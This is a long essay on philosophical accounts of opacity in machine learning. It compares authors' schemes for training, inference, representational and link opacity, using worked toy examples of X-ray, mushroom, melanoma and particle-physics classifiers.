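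On instrumentality, Søgaard compares the units inside a network to compound variables in science. Mass, for example, is the product of volume and density, and a decision tree that uses mass is no harder to understand than one that uses volume and density. If a unit combines too many inputs for people to grasp, he attributes the difficulty to size.

Incrementality cannot cause inference-opacity. A network's random starting weights could in principle happen to match those of a trained network, and the untrained network would be exactly as hard to follow. But incrementality does cause training-opacity when the order of the data can affect the result, because explaining the weights then requires a record of the training history, which engineers usually do not keep.

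One could object that networks may be opaque because they have all these properties at once. Søgaard replies that he has found no small model that is inference-opaque, whatever its other properties. He acknowledges that this does not prove that size is the only sufficient cause. His claim that each kind of opacity stems from a single property therefore rests on the candidates and examples he considered.

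If he is right, making a network linear or replacing its continuous values with discrete ones will not make it transparent. To understand it, people need a smaller model that behaves similarly, but smaller models tend to be less faithful. Even removing 95% of the parameters from a million-parameter network leaves 50,000.

Søgaard adds that human experts are no more transparent. A doctor whose sleep apnoea patients all happened to have bushy eyebrows might start to diagnose the condition by patients' eyebrows without realising it, and no one could print out her reasoning.

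### A network with two weights

A toy version of the X-ray classifier can test these claims. It has two inputs: x₁, the brightness of a corner where one hospital places a metal token, and x₂, the cloudiness of a patch of lung. A single hidden unit computes

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂),

and the program prints "pneumonia" if h is above zero. Both weights start at zero. Training follows the rule for the perceptron, an early neural network. After a missed case of pneumonia, the program adds the inputs to the weights, and after a false alarm it subtracts them.

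The training set has two X-rays, both showing pneumonia. X-ray A has the token and a cloudy lung (1, 1), and X-ray B has only a cloudy lung (0, 1).

| Order of training | Weights after the first X-ray | Weights after the second | h for a new X-ray with a token and a clear lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, "pneumonia" |
| B, then A | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, no pneumonia |

Both networks label both training X-rays correctly, so repeating the training would change nothing. But only one has learned to use the token, solely because the training order differed.

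The network has every property on Søgaard's list except size, and each label it gives is easy to explain, which supports his view of inference-opacity. His view of training-opacity fares less well, because anyone with a record of the order can explain the weights in a few lines. Incrementality is therefore not enough to make this network training-opaque. Training-opacity also depends on whether the record is missing, as Søgaard recognises, and on the length of the training. A full record of a million updates would be as hard to take in as a network with a million weights.

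The example also shows that a model can be inference-transparent to people who don't know what its internal states stand for. Someone who receives only the numbers can explain every output without knowing that x₁ measures a token or that the token identifies a hospital. With the weights 1 and 1, h might stand for brightness in two places, signs of illness, or a mixture of illness and hospital. Neither Søgaard's definition nor his argument about instrumentality requires this knowledge, so the example does not refute him. Besides mass, he considers small models with latent (unobserved) variables, and clustering methods, which sort data into groups that may match no real-world category. He counts both as transparent. That seems right by his definition, since people can follow how such a model works, but they may still not know what one of its groups stands for.

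### When a full record is not enough

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that people may not understand training even if they have the data, the code and all the settings. They call this learning opacity. It is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity because it also covers questions such as why one training run settles quickly and another never does. They contrast learning opacity with prediction opacity, which they describe as not knowing what real-world patterns the finished network encodes.

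Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system, in which the current weights are the state and the update rule determines the next state. They find that training shares three features of the complexity that can make natural systems, such as the weather and animal populations, hard to understand.

One is sensitivity to starting conditions. A simple model of population growth is

xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ).

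After ten steps, x is about 0.530 if it starts at 0.51 and about 0.996 if it starts at 0.52. For networks, Stein and Raidl emphasise the rule for randomly drawing the initial weights. They cite experiments in which changing one parameter of this rule determined whether training converged, and others in which the choice of rule changed the test error by as much as 12%.

Feedback between weights can also make training opaque. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input x by a weight u and then by a weight v, and the loss is (y − uvx)². The rate of change of the loss with respect to u is −2vx(y − uvx), which contains v, and the rate for v likewise contains u. Every update to one weight therefore alters the next update to the other. In a large network, this makes it difficult to find a useful formula for how the weights change during training. Researchers run experiments instead, but these also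 have problems, such as designs that favour the result the researchers hope for.

Training also depends on its context, namely the data and their order. In one experiment, training a network on squares, circles and equilateral triangles before introducing more varied shapes affected how well it classified new images. In another, an invisible change to a single training image reversed the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

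Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity is due to the structure of learning, not to lack of access or cognitive limitations, and that some of it may be irreducible. They make a good case that access is not enough, but their claim about cognitive limitations is harder to accept. On their account, much of what researchers lack is pragmatic understanding, the ability to control a system and anticipate its broad behaviour without exact calculation. This ability depends on what researchers know as well as on the system. For example, the experiments on initial weights also produced rules that engineers now routinely use to make training converge.

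A process can also be sensitive to detail and still be predictable in outline. No one can forecast the weather for a particular day next July, but people know that July in Copenhagen will be warmer than January. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for the right level of detail at which to study training.

### One X-ray classifier, six schemes

To compare the schemes, suppose a company sells a classifier like the pneumonia one that learned to detect hospitals. The table lists six things someone might not know about it. None of the authors discusses this case, so some placements are a matter of interpretation.

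| What is unknown | Burrell | Kaminski, Resch and Küster | Creel | Søgaard | Stein and Raidl | Mann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and weights that the company withholds | Secrecy | Left out | Set aside | Left out | Left out | Concealment |
| How to read the code, for a radiologist | Lack of skill | Social | Set aside | Left out | Left out | Missing skills |
| How common pneumonia was at each hospital in the training data | Secrecy, if withheld | Social | Run | Training | Learning | Dependence on others |
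| How the activations combine into a score | Scale | Mathematical | Functional | Inference | Prediction | Complexity |
| Why training led to weights that track the hospital | Scale | Mathematical | Run | Training | Learning | Complexity |
| What an activation deep in the network stands for | Scale | No clear place | Functional, in part | No clear place | Prediction | Foreign representation |

The schemes differ most on the last row. Only Mann and colleagues give it its own category. Burrell, Creel, and Stein and Raidl group it with the difficulty of following the calculation, although the toy network had only one of these problems.

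### What publication would reveal

If the company published the code, the weights, the training images with their labels, and a record of the training run, secrecy would no longer be an obstacle. If the files included the hospital each X-ray came from, anyone could count how often each hospital's patients had pneumonia. Engineers could recompute any score and rerun the training, at least if their hardware rounded numbers the same way. The radiologist still couldn't read the code, but she could now ask an independent expert to read it.

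Publication is less helpful for understanding why training produced these weights. Researchers can rerun the training and observe every step, or change the order of the data or the initial weights and see what happens. They may still be unable to predict the effect of a change they have not tried.

Publishing a model's files does not by itself reveal what an activation stands for. The files contain no record of whether a given unit tracks a cloudy lung, a metal token or the hospital. Ilyas and colleagues had full access to their model but could not learn from it what their frog patterns meant.

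Access lets researchers test whether an activation carries information about the hospital and whether the network uses that information. But they first have to think of the hospital as something the activation might represent, and they would not get that idea from the published files.

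## What can stay unknown about what a model has learned?

An engineer could replay every step of the X-ray classifier's training without noticing that it had learned to recognise a hospital. Some philosophers therefore separate ignorance about what a model has learned from ignorance about how it works. They have several terms for the first kind of ignorance, which are close but not identical in meaning to "representational opacity".

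Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, report Humphreys' view that people cannot scrutinise or understand how deep networks represent their targets, the things scientists use the networks to study. On this view, the representations are implicit, distributed and extensional. In logic, an extensional description lists the things a term applies to without stating what they have in common. A mushroom guide made up only of photographs sorted into "edible" and "poisonous" would be extensional.

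### How a network learns and what it learns

In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge restates an argument he first made in 2022. People may not know in detail how a complex simulation or a neural network works, or how its output came about. With a neural network, they may also not know what information it has extracted from the data. Boge calls this what-opacity, as opposed to how-opacity, which concerns how training changes the function the network computes.

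His main evidence comes from particle physics. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2018) used networks to distinguish collisions that produce a hypothetical new particle from ordinary ones. To find out which physical quantities the networks relied on, they removed quantities from the data by a kind of reweighting called planing. For example, if a quantity m is high in 80 of 100 new-particle collisions and in 20 of 100 ordinary ones, a program that judged by m alone would be right 80% of the time. Planing weights each collision in inverse proportion to how common its value of m is in its own group, so a new-particle collision counts 1/80 if m is high and 1/20 if m is low. High and low values then have the same total weight in both groups, and judging by m is right only half the time.

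For one version of the new particle, removing its mass in this way was enough to make the network fail. For another version, the network kept some ability until the physicists also removed a quantity related to the angles at which the detectable particles fly off. Boge concludes that the network must have discovered such quantities by itself. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence, because reweighting by mass also weakens anything closely correlated with mass, so the network may have tracked a rough substitute. The result also does not show that any unit or direction inside the network stands for mass.

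What-opacity concerns which properties of the data a network exploits, whereas representational opacity concerns what the network's activations stand for. Researchers can reduce what-opacity by changing the data and measuring performance, without examining the activations.

In 2022, Boge even denied that a network literally contains a model of the patterns in its data. He regards models as tools that conscious agents use, and he thinks the meaning of a network's function comes entirely from what people take its inputs and outputs to be. A tiny network illustrates the point. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes

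h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂.

The network outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The same weights fit two interpretations. If the inputs are truth values, the network computes "one or the other but not both". If they are the positions of two switches in a hallway, it describes a lamp that either switch can turn on or off.

However, the hidden units do have some meaning. On either interpretation, h₁ counts the active inputs and h₂ indicates whether both are active. These descriptions are abstract, but they help explain why the network works. Boge accepts that people can associate units with features such as edges, which he regards as a way for people to build new models of their own. Someone who doubts that classifiers have representations can still call a classifier what-opaque.

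### Is what-opacity special to deep learning?

Boge thinks so because people write the code of a simulation, which contains everything that turns the starting values into results, whereas training a deep network extracts much of this from the data.

He cites a particle-physics benchmark by Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014) that compared deep networks with shallow ones and with boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of if-then rules. Some models received only basic measurements, such as a particle's momentum. Others also received quantities calculated from these, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. The shallow networks and the trees did much better with the calculated quantities. Deep networks given only the basic measurements outperformed both, and adding the calculated quantities improved them little.

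This shows that deep networks need less help from people, but it doesn't show that only deep networks can be what-opaque. Boosted trees also learn from data, and with enough trees it may be unclear which combinations of measurements they use. The argument supports a contrast between learning and simulation better than one between deep learning and other kinds of learning.

Boge also argues that how-opacity and what-opacity are independent, because researchers can study each using variables unrelated to the other. One team measured how much information a network's layers carried about the inputs and labels during training, using arbitrary patterns of dots because the subject matter made no difference. Chang and colleagues varied physical quantities without examining the layers.

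Separate methods alone do not establish independence, though. Physicists can measure the temperature of a gas without mentioning molecules, although the temperature depends entirely on how the molecules move. Boge's criterion also requires the variables to refer to distinct features of the process, but that is part of what he needs to show. Better evidence comes from cases where people have removed only one kind of opacity. For example, researchers discovered that the X-ray network used information about which hospital an image came from, but they did not explain how training had produced the weights that detect it.

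Both physics studies used simulated data, and the physicists already knew which quantities to consider. Boge expects the greatest difficulty in exploratory research, when a network trained without labels points to an unexpected phenomenon that does not fit existing concepts. Physicists could not plane away a relevant quantity that none of them had thought of.

### Opacity for a particular user

Facchini and Termine (2022) argue in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* that a system's opacity depends on who uses the system and for what purpose. They object that computer scientists often call neural networks opaque and small decision trees transparent as if this were a fixed property of each program. Neuroscientists who study vision may find a neural network more transparent than a list of explicit rules, because the network also shows how something built like a brain could do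 the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree just as opaque as a network, because neither reveals the mechanism.

They distinguish three forms:

- Access opacity means that users cannot locate the relevant elements of a system or tell what role these play in it.
- Link opacity means that a system conveys too little about what explains, predicts or controls the phenomenon that scientists use it to study.
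- Semantic opacity means that users cannot give a suitable meaning to what the system has learned, because of the format in which it stores and processes information.

Access opacity can affect the training data, the training procedure or the finished model. As in Creel's scheme, it also depends on the level of description. A biologist who wants to predict cancer may need only a summary of what the program does, while an engineer checking the program's reliability may need the code as well. Data can be inaccessible even when people have the files, for instance if software has converted the original records into numbers that no one can convert back.

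Facchini and Termine divide link opacity according to whether users lack knowledge of causes, mechanisms or laws. They argue that AI systems cannot form hypotheses that go beyond the data. A learning program could discover from measurements that a gas expands as it gets warmer, but Gauss's law refers to an electric field, which physicists postulated to explain how charged objects affect each other at a distance. Facchini and Termine's claim is reasonable for a classifier that returns only a label, but not for language models, which readily propose causes and mechanisms, whether or not the proposals are good.

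Semantic opacity can concern either the content of what a system has learned or the inferences it makes. In a rule-based program, a symbol may refer to a mushroom's gills or spores. A network's weights have no such standard interpretation, because training sets them only to reduce error. The inferences can be unclear even when the content is known. For example, a classifier might compute 0.7 times the activation of an ear unit minus 0.2 times that of a grass unit, which may not match any reasoning about dogs that a person would recognise.

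According to Facchini and Termine, semantic opacity arises when a model has no clear interpretation, when the user lacks the knowledge or ability to understand the interpretation, or when the interpretation is inadequate for the context.

They also say that no form of opacity is sufficient for another, but that semantic opacity causes link opacity whenever users cannot interpret the levels of the model relevant to the phenomenon. These claims are compatible if semantic opacity sometimes affects only irrelevant levels. For example, a biologist who needs only the model's predictions may lose nothing if its intermediate units have no clear meaning.

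### What perfect calculation would leave open

Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, ask which kinds of opacity an ideal calculator could overcome. The demon of the title is an intellect that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, for which nothing in the past or the future would be uncertain. Humphreys' essential opacity depends on the nature of a particular agent, so a process can be essentially opaque to people and transparent to the demon. Boge and Grünke add fundamental opacity, which no agent of any nature could overcome. If E is again the set of relevant elements and K(X, t) is what agent X knows at time t, a process is fundamentally opaque if

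E ⊄ K(X, t) for every X and every t.

They find two kinds of opacity in particle physics that are not fundamental. One comes from complexity. The simulation software for the ATLAS detector at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, combines many physical models in about a million lines of code. The other comes from the method of machine learning. A network's weights change thousands of times without anyone intervening, and the final weights contain no record of the changes. The demon could read all the code and recompute every change. Boge adds that opacity from method differs from complexity, since even when a network is small enough to inspect, what its individual units do may not be clear at first.

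Grünke (2022), in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, discusses another kind of opacity, model-opacity, which arises when the connection between a model and the world is underdetermined. He argues that model-opacity could be a source of fundamental opacity in machine learning, but that opacity is not a problem in principle for gaining knowledge from simulations.

Suppose a network predicts from photographs of leaves which trees will die, and it relies on a yellow pattern between the veins. A fungus and a lack of iron in the soil would both produce this pattern, and the photographs fit either explanation. The demon could calculate the network's output for any image, but it could not determine from these calculations alone whether the network was detecting the fungus or the lack of iron.

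But a botanist could find out by testing the soil, so this ignorance is not fundamental. It would be fundamental only if the two explanations predicted the same result for every possible observation. Bohmian versions of quantum theory may be an example, because they give particles exact velocities that no conceivable experiment could reveal. Image classifiers offer no obvious counterpart, so Grünke is right to say only that model-opacity could be fundamental.

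Grünke also applies these distinctions to chess programs, comparing Stockfish, a traditional engine, with AlphaZero, which uses a neural network. At the time, programmers wrote the rules Stockfish used to judge things such as the safety of a king. AlphaZero learned to judge positions by playing against itself, so people have to work out afterwards what its judgements depend on.

In his more recent article, Boge says that AI does not make opacity deeper, because every level of opacity, including the fundamental one, can occur without AI. He compares networks to measuring instruments. Manufacturers only partly understand how their instruments work, and combining parts from several manufacturers adds uncertainty. On this view, what-opacity would be ignorance about a new subject, but it would be no harder to overcome than ignorance that arises without AI.

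### A classifier with every unit labelled

To see how these terms differ, suppose researchers have labelled all two thousand units in a network that sorts photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous. One unit tracks pale blotches near the rim of the cap, another tracks a wet shine, and another tracks fallen leaves in the background. Each label has passed tests for information, use and error. But none of the labels matches the spores, tissue and ancestry that mycologists use to classify mushrooms, or the substances in mushrooms that they use to explain poisonings.

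| Term | What people lack | Is the mushroom classifier opaque in this sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Representational opacity | Knowledge of what internal states stand for | No |
| What-opacity | Knowledge of which properties of the data the network exploits | Hardly |
| Semantic opacity | A meaning that suits the user and the context | Yes for a mycologist, no for an engineer looking for shortcuts |
| Link opacity | Information about causes, mechanisms or laws | Yes |
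| Model-opacity | Grounds for connecting the model with one phenomenon and not another | Possibly |
| Opacity from complexity | The ability to follow the whole computation | Yes |
| Opacity from method | Knowledge of how training led to these weights | Yes |

Semantic opacity comes closest to representational opacity. The two differ here only because Facchini and Termine count a meaning that is inadequate for the context as a source of semantic opacity. One reason to do so is that a mycologist who asks what the network has learned about poisonous mushrooms wants an answer she can connect with mycology, and "fallen leaves" gives her little to connect.

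Still, the meaning of "fallen leaves" is clear. The mycologist doesn't know what fallen leaves have to do with poison, and link opacity already covers this. It seems better to leave it there, because the remedies differ. People who cannot say what a unit stands for need better methods for interpreting networks, while people who know what it stands for but not how that relates to poison need to study mushrooms. With this change, semantic opacity about content would almost coincide with representational opacity, although it would still depend on the user's abilities. The opacity of inferences would remain separate.

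Link opacity can also remain after model-opacity is removed. The researchers may not know whether the unit for fallen leaves is useful because poisonous species grow in woodland or because the photographers happened to take most pictures of poisonous species there. This is model-opacity, and a survey of where the species grow could remove it. Even if the survey showed that poisonous species prefer woodland, the classifier would remain link-opaque because it would provide no information about what makes them poisonous. Link opacity resembles Emily Sullivan's link uncertainty, but her term refers to missing evidence for the connection between a model and a phenomenon.

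As Beisbart and Räz summarise his view, Humphreys blames representational opacity on three features. The mushroom classifier lacks two of them, because its representations are no longer implicit and each has its own unit. Someone could still argue on Humphreys' view that the classifier is representationally opaque, because it does not represent mushrooms in a way that helps people understand them.

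The physics experiment is almost the opposite case. After planing, the physicists knew their network depended on mass or something close to it, but not which activations carried this information. They had reduced what-opacity, but representational opacity remained. Conversely, the researchers who studied curve detectors can say what these units represent without knowing how much the units contribute to the label "beagle" for a given photograph.

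### One problem or several?

*A logical approach to algorithmic opacity* (Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, 2023) tries to cover the various cases with a single definition. It starts from a gap in Humphreys' account, which relies on the word "know" without explaining it. Someone who correctly guesses that a classifier relies on ears does not know that it does, because knowledge requires more than a true belief. The paper therefore defines an algorithm as opaque to a person at a given time if the person lacks a justification for its input, its procedure or its output.

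They express this in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. For a single image a, let M(a) state which of the properties that the classifier checks are present in a, and let R(x) state that the procedure leads from an image x and its properties to the classifier's verdict. The classifier is opaque to a person if at least one of these holds:

- K¬M(a): the person rules out that the image has these properties.
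- ¬∀x □R(x): the person does not have evidence about the procedure for every possible image.
- B¬R(a): the person disbelieves the result.

Their example is a classifier that separates dogs from everything else by checking head shape, nose shape and whisker length. A user enters a photograph of a cat whose head matches the standard for dogs. She lacks a justification for the input if she is convinced that no cat's head could match. She lacks one for the procedure if she has evidence about how the classifier handles this cat but not about how it would handle a wolf. She lacks one for the output if the classifier labels the cat as a dog and she doesn't believe it.

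The definition is more explicit than Humphreys' about what is missing, and it makes clear that one gap is enough for opacity. Oddly, though, a very simple program that mislabels a cat would count as opaque to a user who notices the mistake, even if she can see exactly what went wrong. More importantly for image classifiers, the example works only if people can already name the properties that the classifier checks. When a network is representationally opaque, nobody can write out M(a) in familiar terms, and the logic does not help.

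Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, starts from what scientists say when they call machine learning opaque. He finds that they have trouble with specific tasks, such as accurately predicting what a model will do, and asks whether Humphreys' epistemic opacity explains these difficulties. He concludes that some machine learning is opaque in Humphreys' sense and that this partly explains them. They also arise because researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions of their models.

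Weinberg's example of a glass of water shows why such descriptions matter. No one can follow every molecule in the glass, but physicists can predict from the temperature and pressure whether the water will freeze or boil. Being unable to follow every step therefore does not by itself produce the symptom.

Lacking higher-level descriptions also differs from representational opacity, although the two often occur together. The account of the curve-detecting circuit is a higher-level description that includes what the units stand for. But a rule that predicts how much a classifier's accuracy falls as images get noisier would be informative without describing the content of any activation. Conversely, the mushroom classifier's two thousand labels provide content but might not form a usable description for predicting its classifications.

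Beisbart sees two ways to clarify the idea of opacity. The term could cover all the difficulties people have with machine learning, or it could refer to a more specific problem that is crucial to explaining them.

Using "opacity" as an umbrella term fits how people already talk. According to Beisbart and Räz, Beisbart proposed a similar notion in 2021, describing opacity as a method's disposition to resist attempts to know and especially to understand it. But the word then explains very little. If opacity means the difficulty of predicting and understanding a model, then saying that scientists cannot predict a network because it is opaque only restates the problem.

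A narrower term could offer a real explanation, which researchers could test by removing the supposed cause and checking whether the difficulty disappears. But the most important factor probably varies with the task. The size of the computation may hold back someone who wants to predict a classifier's labels, while someone looking for shortcuts may not know which properties of the images the classifier exploits, and the mycologist may lack evidence about mushrooms.

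It may be best to use "opacity" as the umbrella term and give each cause its own name. Doctors do this with anaemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells or haemoglobin. The word describes a patient's condition, but treatment depends on whether the cause is a lack of iron, a lack of vitamin B12 or blood loss. Representational opacity would then be one of several causes of the difficulties with image classifiers, and researchers would have to show how much of the difficulty it explains in each case.

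## What can be learned from a classifier whose representations are opaque?

In 2017, Esteva and colleagues trained a network to tell photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from photographs of healthy moles, and reported that it did so better than dermatologists. Nobody can say what most of the network's activations stand for. Philosophers disagree about whether doctors can still learn anything about melanoma from it, and some doubt that such a network represents the disease at all.

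That doubt differs from the doubt about whether an activation represents a curve or a dog's ear. Melanoma is a process in skin cells, and doctors want to understand that process. A photograph of a mole shows brown skin with an uneven border, and a classifier could represent the border without representing anything about the process.

### Idealised models and toy models

Eamon Duede argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that trained networks do represent their targets, but only in the way that highly idealised models do. In a fine-grained model, most parts stand for something in the target. For example, an equation that predicts blood pressure from age, weight and salt intake has one coefficient for each factor, so a doctor can read off what each contributes. At the other extreme are highly idealised models such as the lattice gas, which physicists have used to study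 fluid flow. In this model, time advances in steps and everything happens on a flat grid. It gets the large-scale flow right, but the grid does not describe what water is made of.

Duede argues that a neural network as a whole represents a real target because people give meaning to its inputs and outputs. For example, the input numbers may stand for the colours of a patch of skin, and the output for a diagnosis. He finds no good reason to think that the units and layers in between generally stand for aspects of that target.

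One supposed reason to think that the parts of a network have meanings is that networks build complex concepts out of simple ones, layer by layer. The developers of a network that predicts the energy needed to form a material reported that its first layer grouped the chemical elements much as the periodic table does, and that later layers represented interactions between elements. Duede objects that they assumed the layers were representations of the material without showing it. Each layer transforms the previous layer's output, but that does not make it a representation of the material. A photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting, not the orchard, even though it preserves most of the information about the orchard. Another supposed reason is that the meanings are spread over the whole network. Duede replies that adding one training image or repeating the training would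 then change what every unit contributes, so no unit would have a stable meaning for a scientist to identify.

The last argument proves less than it seems to, because a contribution can change only slightly. Researchers understood the curve detectors in InceptionV1 well enough to rebuild them by hand. But Duede's claim concerns what scientists may assume in general, and understanding one circuit does not entitle them to assume the same of other units. Curve detectors also represent curves in pictures, and a melanoma classifier with fully legible detectors for ragged borders might still have no part that represents anything a tumour does. Duede's warning therefore applies most clearly to scientists who hope to discover a mechanism by examining a network's internals. He does not object to using the outputs, for instance as data for testing a theory.

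Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?* (2023), compares networks to toy models, which are extremely simple and highly idealised models of something real. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Coins of two kinds lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. A coin with eight neighbours stays where it is if three of them match it and moves if only two do. The board ends up segregated even though coins can stay where they are when most of their neighbours are of the other kind.

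Schelling's board differs from every real city in that moving is free and no institution discriminates against anyone. If a model had to resemble its target to represent it, the board would not represent cities, and the melanoma classifier, which receives moles as arrays of 299 by 299 pixels, might not represent moles. Sullivan responds with James Nguyen's account, on which a model represents a target if some rule translates facts about the model into true claims about the target. A photograph of Barack Obama with inverted colours looks less like him than an ordinary one does, but a viewer who knows about the inversion can draw the same conclusions from it. Sullivan treats shrinking a photograph of a mole as a similar case. The comparison is imperfect because shrinking a photograph, unlike inverting its colours, destroys detail that no rule can restore.

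Learning about skin from the melanoma classifier takes two steps. An interpretability method first picks out the features that most influenced a label, such as differences in pigmentation. A rule then turns this result into a claim about skin, for example that moles with such differences are more likely to be melanomas. The claim has to be weaker than the fact about the model. In Schelling's checkerboard model, for example, segregation is inevitable, but the model supports only the claim that mild preferences make real cities susceptible to it.

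Representational opacity makes it hard to establish what a classifier's parts stand for, which is the first step. Schelling decided what his coins represented before he moved them, but nobody has a similar key for the classifier's units. Sullivan replies that the units need not represent anything as long as some high-level facts about the model can be translated into claims about its target. She grants that the right translation may be unknown, and that opacity might matter in that case. Her account explains how an opaque network could represent a disease, but a doctor cannot use it to determine whether a particular network does.

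### Knowledge built into the design

Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026), objects to the comparison with toy models because scientists use networks differently. Someone who reasons with a toy model divides it into parts, says what each part stands for, and works out the consequences. Users of a generic network skip these steps and adopt its output as a claim about the world. Kieval thinks probes and similar methods do not replace these steps, because they explain how the network reaches its outputs and not how the target behaves.

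He also considers accounts that demand no particular relation between model and target. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord require only that scientists be entitled to the conclusions they draw from a model. This entitlement has five parts:

- Scientists can derive the conclusion from the model.
- They have interpreted the model's elements in the light of what they know about the target.
- That interpretation is relevant to their question.
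- Their measurements are sound.
- No known fact defeats the conclusion.

Kieval accepts that users of networks can secure the derivation, the relevance and the measurements, but they do not interpret the elements. A still more permissive reading of Mauricio Suárez's work would count any practice that licenses conclusions about a target. Networks would then qualify, but Kieval worries that this would make the notion trivial. His worry is reasonable, because a tip from someone who works at a racing stable also licenses conclusions about horses without being a model of them.

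His own proposal concerns the network's design. AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, contains operations that, as he describes them, make the estimated distances between amino acids respect the triangle inequality:

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C).

If A is 4 units from B and B is 5 units from C, then A cannot be 12 units from C. Building such knowledge into a network gives scientists some reason to expect that the network has learned something general about its target, even if they cannot read what it has learned. Kieval calls this indirect characterisation, and he thinks networks function as scientific representations only if they have it.

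AlphaFold2 is a less straightforward example than he suggests. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, quote biologists who attribute its success to an essentially complete library of known structures for single protein domains. Others point out that it correctly predicts the fold of a haemoglobin chain without including the heme group, although in nature the chain would never fold that way without it. The triangle inequality holds for any points in space, so it helps the program describe a protein's finished shape but not how the protein folds into it. Whether AlphaFold2 represents its target may therefore depend on whether the target is the shape or the folding.

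Image classifiers have a similar problem. Convolution builds in the assumption that the same pattern can appear anywhere in a picture, which is knowledge about pictures, not lungs. The convolutional networks trained on chest X-rays still learned to recognise hospitals. Kieval's proposal is good advice for scientists who have a theory of their target and are choosing a design, but it is little help to a clinic that has downloaded a standard classifier.

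The three positions differ over an extreme case, a program that consists of a table listing every training photograph of a mole with its diagnosis. Its inputs and outputs have clear meanings, so by Duede's test it has a real target and represents it. By Sullivan's test, it represents those particular moles, since the table translates into true claims about them and no others. Kieval would deny that it is a scientific representation, because no knowledge about skin went into the design. Nobody could learn anything about a new mole from the table. Duede's test is therefore the easiest to pass and the least useful for judging whether scientists can learn from a model.

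### Evidence about the link

Sullivan's earlier article, *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), leaves representation aside and argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon with an opaque model is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. When Schelling published his model of segregation, nobody had tested whether mild preferences for similar neighbors drive people's moves, so the model explained how segregation could arise but not why any real city was segregated. About twenty years later, studies provided some limited evidence that these preferences are among the actual causes. The model could then explain more, although its rules had not changed. What it could explain never depended on which programming language people used to run it, or whether they used a computer at all.

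Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. One is the melanoma classifier. Dermatologists already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, and they decide whether to biopsy a mole partly by how it looks, so the link is strong, at least for white skin, which most of the training photographs show.

Researchers at Mount Sinai trained a network called Deep Patient on the medical records of some 700,000 people to predict 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. Joel Dudley, one of the developers, said, "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work." Deep Patient was more accurate than its competitors but did badly on diabetes without complications, which should have been easy to predict. The developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so little can be inferred about a patient from the fact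 that they were tested. If so, the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, and it is uncertain how its predictions relate to the causes of disease.

The third network classified people as gay or straight from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay and a straight person, it identified which was gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers, Wang and Kosinski, took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But many of the features it tracked were grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which hormones in the womb do not explain. Other evidence also counts against the theory. Here the link is so weak that people can learn nothing about the origins of sexual orientation from the network's accuracy.

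The comparison shows convincingly that the link matters. But all three networks are equally opaque, so it cannot show that opacity is unimportant. Similarly, growing three plants in the same dark room with different amounts of water can show that water matters, but not that light is unimportant.

The link also depends on what the network has learned. If the melanoma classifier responded to ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious moles, dermatologists' knowledge of pigmentation would be irrelevant. Sullivan accepts that people would understand very little from a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs, and she relies on saliency maps to rule out proxies of this kind. Her reliance is too optimistic for the types of map that failed the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. Researchers who want to reduce link uncertainty therefore need to find out which properties of the images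 the network exploits, but Sullivan seems right that they do not need a meaning for every activation.

How strong the link must be depends on the question. A doctor explaining to a patient why a mole needs a biopsy relies on a well-supported link, but a researcher looking for hypotheses can start from a weak one if she then tests them.

### A record of reliability

Many users of a classifier only want labels they can trust. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism, a theory of when such trust is justified, originally for the results of computer simulations. As Buijsman and Durán present it, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, even if she doesn't know how the simulation works. Evidence of reliability can include tests of the program and its results, checks of whether the results are robust, a history of successful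 and unsuccessful uses, and expert judgement.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) discusses a similar argument by Alex John London about medicine. Doctors prescribe drugs whose workings they do not fully understand, because randomised trials have shown that the drugs help. London sees no reason to hold classifiers to a stricter standard.

A classifier's record of accuracy covers only the conditions in which people compiled it. Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on 1,000 scans. It correctly labels 912 of the 950 scans from the old machine (96%) but only 30 of the 50 from a new one (60%), so its overall accuracy is 94.2%. If the hospital then retires the old machine, accuracy drops to 60%, and the labels themselves don't show the drop.

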